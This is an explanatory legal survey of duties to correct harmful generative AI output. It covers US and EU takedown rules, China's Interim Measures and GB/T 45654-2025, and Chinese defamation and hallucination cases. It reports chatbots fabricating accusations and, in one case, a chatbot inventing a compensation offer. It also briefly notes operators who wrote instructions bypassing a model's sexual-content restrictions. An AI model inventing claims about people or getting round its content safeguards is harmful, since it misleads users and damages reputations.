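# Duties of AI developers to correct misuse of their models' outputs

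## What a duty to correct AI output consists of

Generative AI systems like ChatGPT sometimes produce text, images, sound or video that breaks the law or harms someone, such as a false accusation against a real person or a sexual image of somebody who never posed for it. A correction duty is a legal duty to act once a harmful output exists. Depending on the law, a company may have to remove the output, keep it from recurring, change the system behind it, or inform other people.

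Duties to correct AI output come from different kinds of law. China wrote one into its rules for generative AI. The European Union relies on its laws on online platforms, AI and personal data, while German and American courts address correction through defamation cases. Newer statutes on sexual deepfakes set deadlines for removal. These laws differ widely, but they can be compared on six points: who bears the duty, what triggers it, what the bearer must do, by when, how far the duty reaches, and what the consequences of failure are.

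Changing one part of a duty can turn it from easy to impossible. Suppose a law gives a company two days to remove a false statement. An employee can do this in minutes if the duty covers one web page, but the company may have no way to comply if the duty covers every later answer with the same meaning, in any wording and any language.

### Invented falsehoods and deliberate misuse

Harmful output arises in two main ways. In the first, the system generates a falsehood nobody asked for. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) gives an example involving one of its coauthors. ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, generated a false claim that Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, was liable for misappropriating trade secrets. A language model composes an answer by predicting likely next words from the prompt and the words already in the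 answer. For people who appear often in the training data, the prediction tends to match the record. For others, the model falls back on statistical associations, such as the one between Lemley and trade secrets, a subject he has written academic articles about. Such false claims often come with fabricated quotations and newspaper sources, so they read like true ones.

In a case of deliberate misuse, a user asks a chatbot for a fake news story in which a named official embezzles public money, then posts it as genuine. The James Madison Institute's *AI free speech and fitting LLMs into existing law*, a think-tank article, argues that the provider (the company that offers the AI service to the public) should not be liable because the user is the originating speaker, though it adds that the model should ideally refuse. Hilbert (2026) takes a stricter view in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility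 Flows*, arguing that responsibility can shift towards a user who gets round reasonable safeguards, but that the provider stays liable if its safeguards were inadequate.

A better model would not invent falsehoods. Deliberate misuse is harder to correct this way, because the model did what the user asked, and the user can switch to another tool if the developer changes the model. Some cases fall in between, such as when a user receives an invented falsehood, knows that chatbots often get such things wrong, and shares it as true anyway. Henderson and colleagues think that user may be liable too.

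### From developer to victim

The fake embezzlement story involves several parties. A developer trains the model, and a provider, often the same company, offers it as a chatbot. The user requests the story, a platform such as a social network carries the post, and an audience reads it. The official, who is the victim, may never have used the chatbot.

No one party can undo the harm alone. The platform can delete the post but has no access to the model. The developer can change the model but not what appears on the social network, and the provider can filter only its own chatbot's output. The victim usually knows best that the story is false but cannot change any of these systems.

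Hilbert divides responsibility for an AI output into five layers: the choice of what the system optimises for, its training, its deployment, the user's prompt, and a continuing duty of care while the system is in use. Each party's responsibility depends on how specifically it intended the kind of harm that followed, or how well it could foresee that harm. Developers answer for the system's general tendencies and known failures, deployers for their choice of audience and safeguards, and users for their prompts. The continuing duty of care is the layer closest to a duty to correct. Hilbert lists operators and end users under it, but elsewhere he writes of each party's obligation to monitor and respond. This leaves some doubt about how much he expects of a developer after release, even though only the developer of a closed model can retrain it.

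Such a scheme is harder to apply than to draw up. Harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether existing liability law can deal with this problem.

Lawmakers can also turn to whoever is able to help, regardless of fault. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the bloc's main law on online platforms, takes this approach to illegal content online. Users should be responsible for what they supply, but requests to act should generally go to the provider with the "technical and operational ability to act against specific items of illegal content".

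Someone also has to notice the harm, and it is seldom the company. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in a public database of AI failures. Internal monitoring had caught 24 of them, or 5%. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings. The figure probably overstates the problem, since a fault that a company finds and fixes quietly may never enter the database. The sample also excludes malicious misuse, so the finding applies to system failures, not to the fake embezzlement story. Still, it suggests that a duty that begins only when the company discovers a harm would often begin late.

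A duty that begins with a complaint avoids this difficulty but needs a rule about what the complaint must contain. For chatbots, the James Madison Institute proposes that the complaint identify the exact prompt and output. A person who saw the output on their own screen can provide these, but a victim who heard about it from a stranger may not have them.

### Four things that "correct" can mean

Deleting an output, such as a shared chat page, an image in a gallery or a post, removes only that copy. The model is unchanged and can produce the same thing again.

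To try to prevent the output from being repeated, a provider can use an output filter, which is software outside the model that blocks or rewrites certain requests or answers. The provider can also change the model itself, for instance through further training, but this affects everyone who uses the new version, including people who never asked about the victim.

Informing people is also a separate act. It may mean notifying the victim, issuing a retraction to those who read the falsehood, or reporting to a regulator. Laws easily omit it, but the other three acts cannot replace it, because readers who already believe that the official stole public money learn nothing from a deleted post or a retrained model.

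Article 14 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI requires several of these acts together. Providers that discover illegal content must stop generating or transmitting it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities, according to the English text on the legal database CYRILLA.

### Why takedown rules fit stored files

The best-known correction procedure, notice and takedown, is older than generative AI. It requires an intermediary to act on unlawful content once someone reports it. The United States adopted this system for copyright in 1998, in section 512 of its copyright statute, and the EU followed in 2000 with a broader law for online intermediaries. In *AI and digital governance*, Chaudhry gives three aims behind these regimes: economic growth, free speech, and some encouragement for intermediaries to deal with illegal material. A web host could not read everything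 its customers uploaded, and might have refused to carry much of it if it feared a lawsuit over every file.

These rules assume that someone other than the host supplied the content and that a complaint can identify its location. The US provision, in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, covers "storage at the direction of a user", and a notice under it must contain enough information for the host to locate the material. The European Union likewise exempts hosts for information their users provide but not for information that comes from the host itself.

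A chatbot's answer fits neither assumption well, because the user supplies a question and the provider's system composes the reply. Lin and Guan (2025) make this point about copyright in *From safe harbours to AI harbours*. They add that several companies share responsibility for the output, and that it goes straight to the user, where a rights holder can hardly detect it. Even if a victim finds the answer, there is nothing to "take down", as Henderson and colleagues put it, because ChatGPT generates much of its text afresh for each query.

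Hilbert compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides. The developer shapes the odds through training data and design but does not choose any particular throw. On this view, deleting an answer does not change the model that produced it. Later users who ask about the official may still read the same accusation in different words, such as that he "stole from the city" or "resigned over missing funds".

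A filter can catch some of this. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, outlines one that would look for the complainant's name near the fabricated statement, and acknowledges that it would block some harmless mentions of the person and let through some versions of the falsehood. A stricter filter catches more rewordings but causes more over-removal, the blocking of lawful content to avoid liability. Over-removal could be considerable if the victim shares a name with other people or is in the news for some other reason.

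Takedown still works for AI outputs that persist, for example on a public web page. Henderson and colleagues would consider extending it to persistent errors that a developer has heard about, but they warn that people abuse takedown systems to suppress true statements. Lin and Guan would keep the bargain behind takedown but change its terms, with separate obligations for data suppliers, model developers and the companies that deploy the models.

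### Safe harbours and the liability behind them

That bargain is a safe harbour, which protects an intermediary from liability for other people's content, usually on condition that it acts once informed. The condition is optional rather than a true duty. Under American copyright law, responding to a takedown notice is always voluntary, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*. A host that ignores the notice breaks no rule, but it loses its protection and may be held liable if sued. Other correction duties are mandatory, and a safe harbour does not always block them. EU courts and authorities can order a host to end or prevent an infringement even when the host qualifies for the exemption.

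The shield's value depends on the liability a defendant would face without it. Under fault-based liability, a defendant pays only if it acted intentionally or failed to take reasonable care. The usual form is negligence, where the victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a harm for which the law gives a remedy (*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, 2025). Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities and to many questions about defective products.

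A complaint has a different effect under each rule. Where liability depends on fault, a precise complaint can make a company liable, because a company that knows of a particular falsehood and does nothing will struggle to show that it took care. General awareness that chatbots make mistakes may not be enough. Under strict liability, the company owes compensation from the start, and prompt correction only keeps the damage from growing. Henderson and colleagues reject strict liability for AI speech because they fear it could shut down a promising industry. They would hold a company liable for false speech only if it had not used standard practices for reducing that risk when designing its system, and would give companies that follow those practices a safe harbour of their own.

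A recent American case shows how closely safe harbours and liability depend on each other. A jury had ordered the internet provider Cox to pay $1 billion for continuing to serve customers whom music companies had repeatedly reported for illegal downloads. In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed, holding that a provider is not liable merely for knowing what its customers do; it must have induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) expects the ruling to protect AI companies too when their users infringe copyright. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, objected that internet providers now have little reason to meet the conditions of the safe harbour. If she is right, a takedown system can fall out of use even when the law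 behind it has not changed.

### Before release and after harm

Correction duties apply after something has gone wrong. Other duties apply before release, such as testing a system, assessing its risks or obtaining a licence. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that such precautions cannot be enough for AI, because some harms appear only when people use a system in real settings. In the case of the fake embezzlement story, a pre-release test could show whether a model will write false news about officials in general, but testers could not list in advance every official a user might target.

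Remedies after harm are slow, since lawsuits take years while a chatbot answers millions of people a week. Hilbert therefore wants some systems with severe consequences to be authorised before release, and notes that the public institutes that now evaluate AI models cannot order a recall.

In product liability, the victim sues after the harm, but the standard American test is whether the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". That test does not settle what a company must do when it learns of a fault a year later, and a duty to correct can fill this gap.

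Mumtaz and colleagues found some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of the incidents they studied, mostly in reaction to events, and signs of continuous monitoring in 9.4%. They searched public reports for keywords, so they would have missed any monitoring that the reports didn't mention. Even so, withdrawing a system after a public failure seems much more common than routinely checking for failures early.

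Correction also takes preparation. A web host must register an agent to receive complaints before it can claim the American safe harbour. The table follows a complaint about a pirated film that a customer uploaded to the host's servers.

| Part of the duty | Takedown of a pirated film under US copyright law |
|---|---|
| Who bears it | The web host that stores the film for its customer |
| What triggers it | A signed notice that identifies the film and helps the host locate the copy, or the host's own knowledge of the infringement |
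| What the host must do | Remove the copy or disable access to it, and tell the customer. If the customer objects, restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues |
| By when | "Expeditiously", with no fixed number of hours; larger hosts generally have to move faster |
| How far it reaches | The copy in the notice; the host has no duty to search for others |
| What failure costs | The safe harbour. The owner must still prove the host liable, and can then seek statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful |

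## China's duty to stop, remove, retrain and report

China's main rule on harmful AI output is Article 14 of the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Like American takedown law, under which a host must remove a file, Article 14 requires removal, but it also requires the company to correct the system that produced the output. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect that August.

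The Measures bind providers, meaning anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, sound or video to the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or internal use. A developer that sells access to its model through an API (an interface that other companies' software can call) counts as a provider. On a plain reading, a small firm that builds a chatbot on that API does too. The small firm can delete and filter answers, but it usually cannot retrain the model, and Article 14 has no rule for dividing these tasks between the firm and the developer.

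### From discovery to report

The duty begins when a provider discovers illegal content, which on its own could reward companies for not looking. An older set of rules, the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in force since January 2023, removes much of that incentive. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for AI-generated or AI-edited content, including chatbot dialogue. Article 10 requires providers to review both user inputs and system outputs, with software or by hand. Providers must also keep a library of features for recognising illegal and "negative" content, and store the related logs. Unlike an American web host, a Chinese chatbot provider therefore has to look for illegal material before anyone complains.

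A complaint can also start this process. Article 15 of the Interim Measures requires companies to provide an easy complaint portal, publish their procedure and the time limits they set for responding, and give feedback on the outcome. The portal must be open to the public as well as to users, and the article does not require complainants to supply the exact prompt. The official in the fake embezzlement story could therefore complain after only hearing about it from a stranger.

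Once the provider knows, it must "promptly" take measures such as stopping generation, stopping transmission and removing the content. For the embezzlement story, that would mean blocking further requests for it, no longer sending it, and deleting copies saved on the provider's own service.

The provider must then make corrections through "measures such as model optimization training". Article 7 of the Measures lists optimisation training separately from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, so Article 14 seems to mean a shorter additional round of training rather than a new model. The phrase "such as" allows other methods, and a provider could argue that a better output filter is enough. CYRILLA's translation has "rectification" where another English version has "corrections", but neither word specifies how much of the model must change.

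The last step is a report to the authorities. Article 14 does not require the provider to tell the victim or anyone who read the falsehood. Article 11 of the deep synthesis rules partly fills this gap. A provider that discovers someone has used its service to make or spread false information must promptly take measures to dispel the rumour, keep records and report the case. This comes close to a duty to publish a retraction, though the rules do not specify how a provider should reach people who saw the story on another platform.

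Under the second paragraph of Article 14, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities must act, for example by warning the user, limiting what the account can do, or suspending or ending the service. It must also keep the records and report to the authorities. These measures suit deliberate misuse better than retraining does, since the person who ordered the fake story may ask for another. Unlike an ordinary account ban, a report can also lead officials to a particular person, because the deep synthesis rules make providers verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number or identity card.

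### The three-month deadline that disappeared

The draft version of Article 14 was stricter. It appeared as Article 15 of the Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), which the CAC published in April. When a provider found non-compliant content, or a user reported it, the provider had to filter it and, within three months, use methods such as optimisation training to stop the system from generating it again.

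The deadline is the best-known difference between the two texts, but the draft also required providers to prevent "repeat generation", a stay-down duty that applied to the model itself. The final text requires corrective measures but does not require them to succeed. This matters a great deal for language models, because a provider can show that it ran another round of training much more easily than it can show that no prompt will ever produce the same content again.

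The trigger became narrower too. The draft applied to any output that broke its requirements, one of which was that generated content be "true and accurate". Read literally, it would have imposed a three-month deadline whenever a chatbot gave the wrong year for a battle. Article 14 of the final Measures applies to illegal content, and on accuracy the Measures only require providers to take effective steps to improve it. The duty still covers a false accusation of embezzlement, because the Measures protect reputation, but it generally wouldn't cover a harmless error like the wrong year.

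Lawyers who advised companies at the time welcomed the changes. *平衡与发展* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, described the changes as more tolerant of a technology that was not yet mature. *新法速递 |《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (Cai, 2023), a comparison of the two texts for the law firm Zhong Lun, called the final duties more restrained.

In some respects, though, the final text is stricter than the draft. It added a duty to report illegal output to the authorities. It also dropped the three-month deadline, so a provider can no longer claim that the law allows it three months. Article 21 still lets regulators order corrections within a fixed period in individual cases. Losing the deadline probably hurts victims most, because the final text requires only that providers act "promptly". In the English translations, that word appears beside the removal step and may not cover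 retraining at all.

### The provider as producer

Article 9 of the Interim Measures gives providers the responsibility of "producers of online information content", which rules out any safe-harbour argument, at least with regulators. The draft more bluntly made the provider responsible as the producer of whatever its product generated. Under either wording, a provider cannot easily argue to the CAC that the user was the real author of the embezzlement story.

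Chinese civil courts, rather than Article 9, determine what damages the provider owes the official, based on whether the provider did enough.

Regulators can inspect the providers labelled as producers. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms on request, and to give technical help. An official who doubts that a company corrected its model can therefore ask to see how it did so. Article 20 lets the CAC have other bodies take technical measures against services offered from abroad that break the rules.

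### How a national standard tests compliance

"Model optimization training" is too vague for an engineer to work from. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since November 2025, provides the detail. It appears in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). "GB/T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but it carries more weight in practice because it supports the filing process required of services able to influence public opinion.

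The standard lists 31 safety risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", nine discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven individual rights, including reputation, likeness and privacy. The remaining two risks apply only to sensitive uses like medical information. Assessors then run three tests on the model.

| What the test measures | Questions | Pass mark |
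|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are safe | Two samples of at least 1,000, one for human judges and one for software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Whether the model refuses when it should | At least 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers when it should | At least 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

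The first test applies to the model's raw answers, before filtering. A provider should therefore fail if its model gives unsafe answers, even if its filter is excellent. This lends some support to the idea that the model itself must improve. The third test discourages over-removal. Its subjects include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss all sensitive subjects.

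The pass marks are also generous. A model can give unsafe answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass, and the result depends on the total, not on each risk. The bank needs at least 50 questions for every risk in the first two groups but only 20 for each of the others. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum 140 on individual rights, a model that failed only those 140 would score about 93% and pass. A model that failed only the minimum 400 questions on socialist core values would score 80% and fail. Nothing suggests that real models fail this unevenly, but a pass is weak evidence about defamation.

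Providers need to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and update it at least weekly. They need to update the question banks at least monthly. The keyword library again has to cover only the first two groups of risks, so providers don't have to include a private person's name.

The standard's requirements for services after launch are closer to Article 14. Providers must monitor their services continuously and deal promptly with safety problems. They must also improve the model through targeted fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards better answers) or other methods. They must have a procedure for reassessing safety after any important update, since training that fixes one fault can cause another. They must publish rules for suspending users who keep entering illegal requests, and employ enough monitoring staff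 for the size of the service. The staff's duties include collecting and analysing complaints from outside.

Assessors check these later duties mainly through documents. They look at whether a monitoring system exists, whether the logs show that someone handled the problems, and whether a safety assessment followed each major update, but not at whether the model has stopped repeating a particular falsehood. A provider could therefore pass every check while its model still sometimes produced the embezzlement story in response to the official's name. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also consider it unclear how far China can enforce the standard's stricter parts when its AI companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

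Because the provider no longer controls every copy of a model that runs on phones, the standard requires a safety module on the device, regular updates to the module's keywords whenever the phone is online, and a way to send out patches. Users who have gone a long time without a major update should get repeated reminders, but a phone that stays offline keeps the old model.

### What counts as illegal

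These steps depend on what the law forbids. Article 4 of the Interim Measures bans obscenity, ethnic hatred, incitement to terrorism, and violations of privacy, reputation and likeness, much of which other countries also restrict. It also bans content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, undermines national unity, or harms "the nation's image", and it requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values".

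CSET's translators wrote that a 2024 draft of the same standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, mainly aimed to stop AI systems from generating content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Their examples included pornography, defamation, copyright infringement and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

The steps in Article 14 can be applied to an unwelcome truth as easily as to a lie. This is a drawback for governments that may find the article attractive because it names, in one sentence, all the right steps for making AI companies fix their models. If the embezzlement story were true, an American defamation claim would fail, because truth is a defence. A Chinese provider would still have to consider whether the story harmed the nation's image or social stability, and might well delete it to be safe. It would then train the model to avoid the subject and report the case to the state,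 perhaps with the user's name.

Article 14 has few protections against this. The provider decides what is illegal, with no court involved. The deep synthesis rules require a portal for users' appeals, but those appeals go to the same company, and users have no equivalent of the American counter-notice, which can force a host to restore material. The 5% limit on refusals is a real check, but it applies to the average across test questions and gives no remedy to a person whose lawful request the system blocked.

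Another government could apply the four steps to a much shorter list of illegal content and have a court or an independent body hear disputes. Evidence that the rule works in China would not easily apply to that law, because Chinese providers invest in monitoring under a regulator that can stop their service from launching and that cares most about political content. It is hard to infer from this how well they would protect an ordinary person's reputation under a narrower law.

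### What regulators have enforced

The government's strongest means of enforcement is its control over permission to operate. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and another 955 applications built on filed models had registered with local offices, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Applications already online should display the name and filing number of the model they use. This helps with correction because a victim can find out whose model generated a falsehood, even if it appeared in a little-known app.

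Penalties after launch are less clear. The April 2023 draft of the Measures would have added fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law supplied a penalty, but the final version dropped them. Under Article 21, regulators instead apply existing statutes, beginning with the Cybersecurity Law. Where these set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, public criticism and orders to correct. If the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they must order it to suspend the service. China raised several of the Cybersecurity Law's fines from January 2026, so a breach of the Measures can now bring a larger fine without any change to the Measures.

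Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes ten typical enforcement cases that the CAC published in September 2026, two of which involved generative AI. A company in Sichuan ran a chat and image service inside the WeChat app without labelling its output as AI-generated or meeting the rules on security assessment, and regulators ordered the service offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions on to several other firms' models, also without an assessment. Regulators warned it and ordered it to correct the problem and deal strictly with the staff responsible. Both cases concerned steps the companies had skipped before release, rather than a failure to act after a harmful answer.

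Campaigns reach far more services than individual cases do. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that on April 30, 2026 the CAC announced a four-month drive against AI-generated disinformation and other malicious content. The drive also targeted large models' registration and safety review. By early July, regulators had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, removed over 6 million pieces of content and acted against 26,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). They had also taken down nine open-source datasets, an unusual step because it affects the data used to train other people's models. The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports that a similar campaign a year earlier had dealt with only about 3,500 products by June.

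The second stage, which concentrated on false information, impersonation and harm to minors, removed another 5.61 million items and dealt with 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). These totals count enforcement actions without separating a forged video of a real person from a political joke, or a chatbot's answer from a social network post. The regulator gave no figure for how much of the material reappeared.

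The CAC's national notices on the campaign and on the September cases contain no order to retrain a model. The closest measure was in Zhejiang province, where regulators organised what the first-stage summary calls targeted rectification. Companies had to improve how well their systems judged meaning and run frequent regression tests, which repeat old test questions to see whether earlier faults have returned. This may well have involved some training, but the summary does not say so. A provincial office might also have ordered retraining in a penalty decision that does not appear in the national notices.

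Companies' actions during the campaign suggest the same conclusion. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of content against digital fingerprints. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, built a separate model to review conversations in which a user's intention changes partway through. DeepSeek added checks for malicious samples to its data collection. ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Baidu's Ernie Bot tightened their review of training material and output. Most of these measures filter content or screen data, and none is a published case of a company retraining a model because of one illegal answer. Such cases may still exist. Under Article 14, providers report to the authorities, who need not publish the reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies obey the duty to retrain or mostly ignore it.

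New legislation may change these duties. In July 2026 the CAC published a draft revision of China's general rules for internet services, which date from 2000. The revised text has 94 articles and a new section on "intelligent information services", according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). The official summary mentions labels, limits on recommendation algorithms, a stronger response to serious AI risks and a blacklist for the worst offenders, but not retraining. Wang Limei, a law professor in Beijing, said in CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) that clear duties and liability would push platforms to invest in reviewing content instead of using "safe harbour" rules to escape supervision.

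China still had no single national law on AI in early November 2026, when its economic planning agency promised to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

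## How Chinese courts judge whether a provider did enough

Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires a provider to act on illegal output even if the provider was not to blame for it. A victim seeking compensation has to show more, because under Article 1165 of China's Civil Code a defendant generally pays for harm only if it was at fault. Courts have begun to apply this rule to chatbots. The known cases are few, and none settles the law. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chinese judgments inform later courts without binding them.

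### An invented campus

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a vocational college in Yunnan province, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the claim. It also generated an offer of 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information proved wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

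The court dismissed his claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains the reasoning. The offer of money did not bind the company, because an AI system has no legal personality and the company had not used it to make such promises. The court also classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so strict liability for defective products did not apply and Liang had to prove fault. He also had to prove harm, but according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court found that the false information had not affected his later decisions.

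In deciding fault, the court distinguished illegal content from content that is merely inaccurate. Providers have a stricter duty to review for illegal content. They must take effective steps to improve accuracy but need not guarantee it, because no company can currently check every answer to every possible question. Article 14 makes a similar distinction.

The company still had to warn users about the chatbot's limits and use the technical safeguards that are standard in the industry. It had displayed a prominent notice telling users to treat answers as reference material and check them carefully. The court accepted the model's completed national filing and the company's several layers of protection around it as evidence of safeguards. Judge Xiao Wan of the Hangzhou court told Xinhua, in a report carried by 浙江法治报 (2026), that the question is whether a developer used measures that are common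 in the industry and known to work. The court would expect more from services in fields such as healthcare or psychological counselling.

This test mostly concerns what a company did before the answer appeared. Liang corrected the chatbot, but the published accounts mention no complaint to the company, so the court did not have to decide what a company owes someone who reports an error. An industry standard may also give victims little help, because if no provider fixes individual falsehoods after a complaint, a provider that ignores one is doing what its competitors do. The national filing is also weak evidence that a provider did enough in reputation cases, because its pass marks are generous.

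### A lawyer's false conviction

A second case involved the kind of content for which the Hangzhou court would expect stricter review. Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, sued the search company Baidu after its AI answer feature stated that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion. The answer included a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe and linked to a criminal judgment against another man with the same name.

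Red Star News's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026) reports that on September 25, 2024, Li found that Baidu was suggesting searches about his supposed conviction and release from prison. Two days later he sent a formal letter to Baidu's legal department and complained through other channels, including a government hotline. Baidu replied by phone and email. On September 30, Li recorded the false answer about the explosion.

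Baidu argued that its model had trouble telling people with the same name apart, that the error was a rare accident it could not have foreseen, and that the law should protect neutral technology. It also blamed the search query, which asked how many years Li had been sentenced to. Li replied that he had only clicked on a phrase Baidu suggested. A district court in Nanjing ruled for Li, and the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling, which became widely known in May and June 2026.

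The courts reportedly found Baidu at fault because its own system had combined the text and the photograph into a statement that clearly pointed to Li, not because Baidu had failed to correct the problem after he reported it. They found nothing unlawful in the search suggestions, although one of these had led him to the false answer.

Baidu's later correction did affect what Li received. He had asked for deletion of all the false information, an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan for lost working time, and damages for emotional distress. The courts ordered only a written apology. According to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), they awarded no money because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken remedial steps afterwards.

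The judgment therefore required little of Baidu, but Baidu did not apologise until Li asked the court to enforce it. Baidu has also applied for a retrial. When Li confirmed on September 22, 2026 that he had received the apology, he did not know whether the court would grant the retrial.

By then Baidu's chatbot had stopped answering questions about Li Xiaoliang. When a reporter asked who he was, it returned a message that it had found nothing relevant, though questions about other lawyers worked normally. If Baidu blocked the name on purpose, it went further than the judgment required. The block prevents the old falsehood from recurring, but it also hides accurate information about Li's practice and affects everyone who shares his name. Li is considering another lawsuit over it.

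Baidu's argument about the limits of the technology resembles the one that succeeded in Hangzhou. The outcomes probably differed because a false criminal record, unlike false information about a campus, damages a person's reputation. Xu Minchuan, a law professor quoted by Legal Daily, thinks Baidu could have prevented this kind of high-risk error but didn't. Other scholars propose that platforms check any claim about crime against an authoritative database or several sources. That alone would not have protected Li, because the criminal judgment was real. Baidu also needed to check whether it was about him.

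MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes the ruling as stopping short of strict liability, but in practice the difference may be slight. AI search answers routinely combine material from several sources, and if combining it wrongly is enough to prove fault, a provider will find it hard to show that it was careful. The courts may have had further reasons, but press accounts of the judgment give only this one.

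### Whether the notice rule protects AI providers

Li's complaints would have mattered more under Articles 1195 to 1197 of the Civil Code, China's version of notice and takedown. Suppose a user posts a false accusation on a social network. If the network knew or should have known about the post and did nothing, it shares liability with the user. If it learned of the post only from the victim's notice, it owes no damages if it acts promptly, but otherwise shares liability for the additional harm.

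Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, argues that this rule does not protect AI providers. In *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (Cheng, 2026), an article on AI and the right to reputation, he reasons that the rule exists for companies that transmit or store what users supply and take no part in composing it. An AI company does take part, because it selects and labels the training data, designs the algorithm and trains the model. This work sets the probabilities behind every answer, even though the company does not intervene in any particular one. Chinese regulations impose duties on providers because they have this control. Cheng concludes that the output is the provider's own act and that the provider is liable for it if at fault.

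Other Chinese scholars disagree, including Xu Wei, whose work Cheng discusses. Xu argues that AI providers have less control over their output than ordinary content providers do. A newspaper editor can read an article before printing it, but nobody at an AI company reads each answer before the user does. Xu adds that Chinese law has few rules on the liability of content providers, so placing AI companies in that category would disrupt the existing system.

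Cheng accepts that providers cannot fully control what their models generate. He would consider this when deciding whether a provider was at fault, while Xu would use it to decide what kind of company the provider is. This matters most for the first false answer, before anyone has complained. Under the notice rule, a provider that neither knew nor should have known of the problem would owe nothing for that answer, but on Cheng's view it could owe damages if careless design or training caused the error.

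Cheng's argument from control is strongest for a company that trains its own model. It is weaker for a small firm that rents a model through an API, since that firm chose neither the data nor the algorithm. Chinese courts have still held such operators responsible. In an extreme criminal case, two men ran Alienchat, a companion app built on a language model from abroad, and wrote instructions that bypassed its restrictions on sexual content. On December 3, 2026, a Shanghai appeal court convicted them of making and spreading obscene material for profit, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). They had not trained the model, but unlike most API customers, they had deliberately changed its behaviour.

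In Cheng's scheme, notice still serves as evidence of fault. He argues that a provider acts intentionally if it knows, or should know, that its model generates defamatory claims and does nothing to stop or correct them. Breaking a legal duty meant to prevent false output, such as one in the Interim Measures, can prove negligence. But these duties require a provider to take certain steps, so one that took them has not broken the law merely because another falsehood appeared. The court would then ask what the technology of the time allowed.

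When an answer draws on a live web search, Cheng compares the provider to someone who republishes other people's reports and must make reasonable checks. A working link to a real source is normally enough, while an invented link shows negligence. Li's case fits neither, because the link was real but the source was about someone else.

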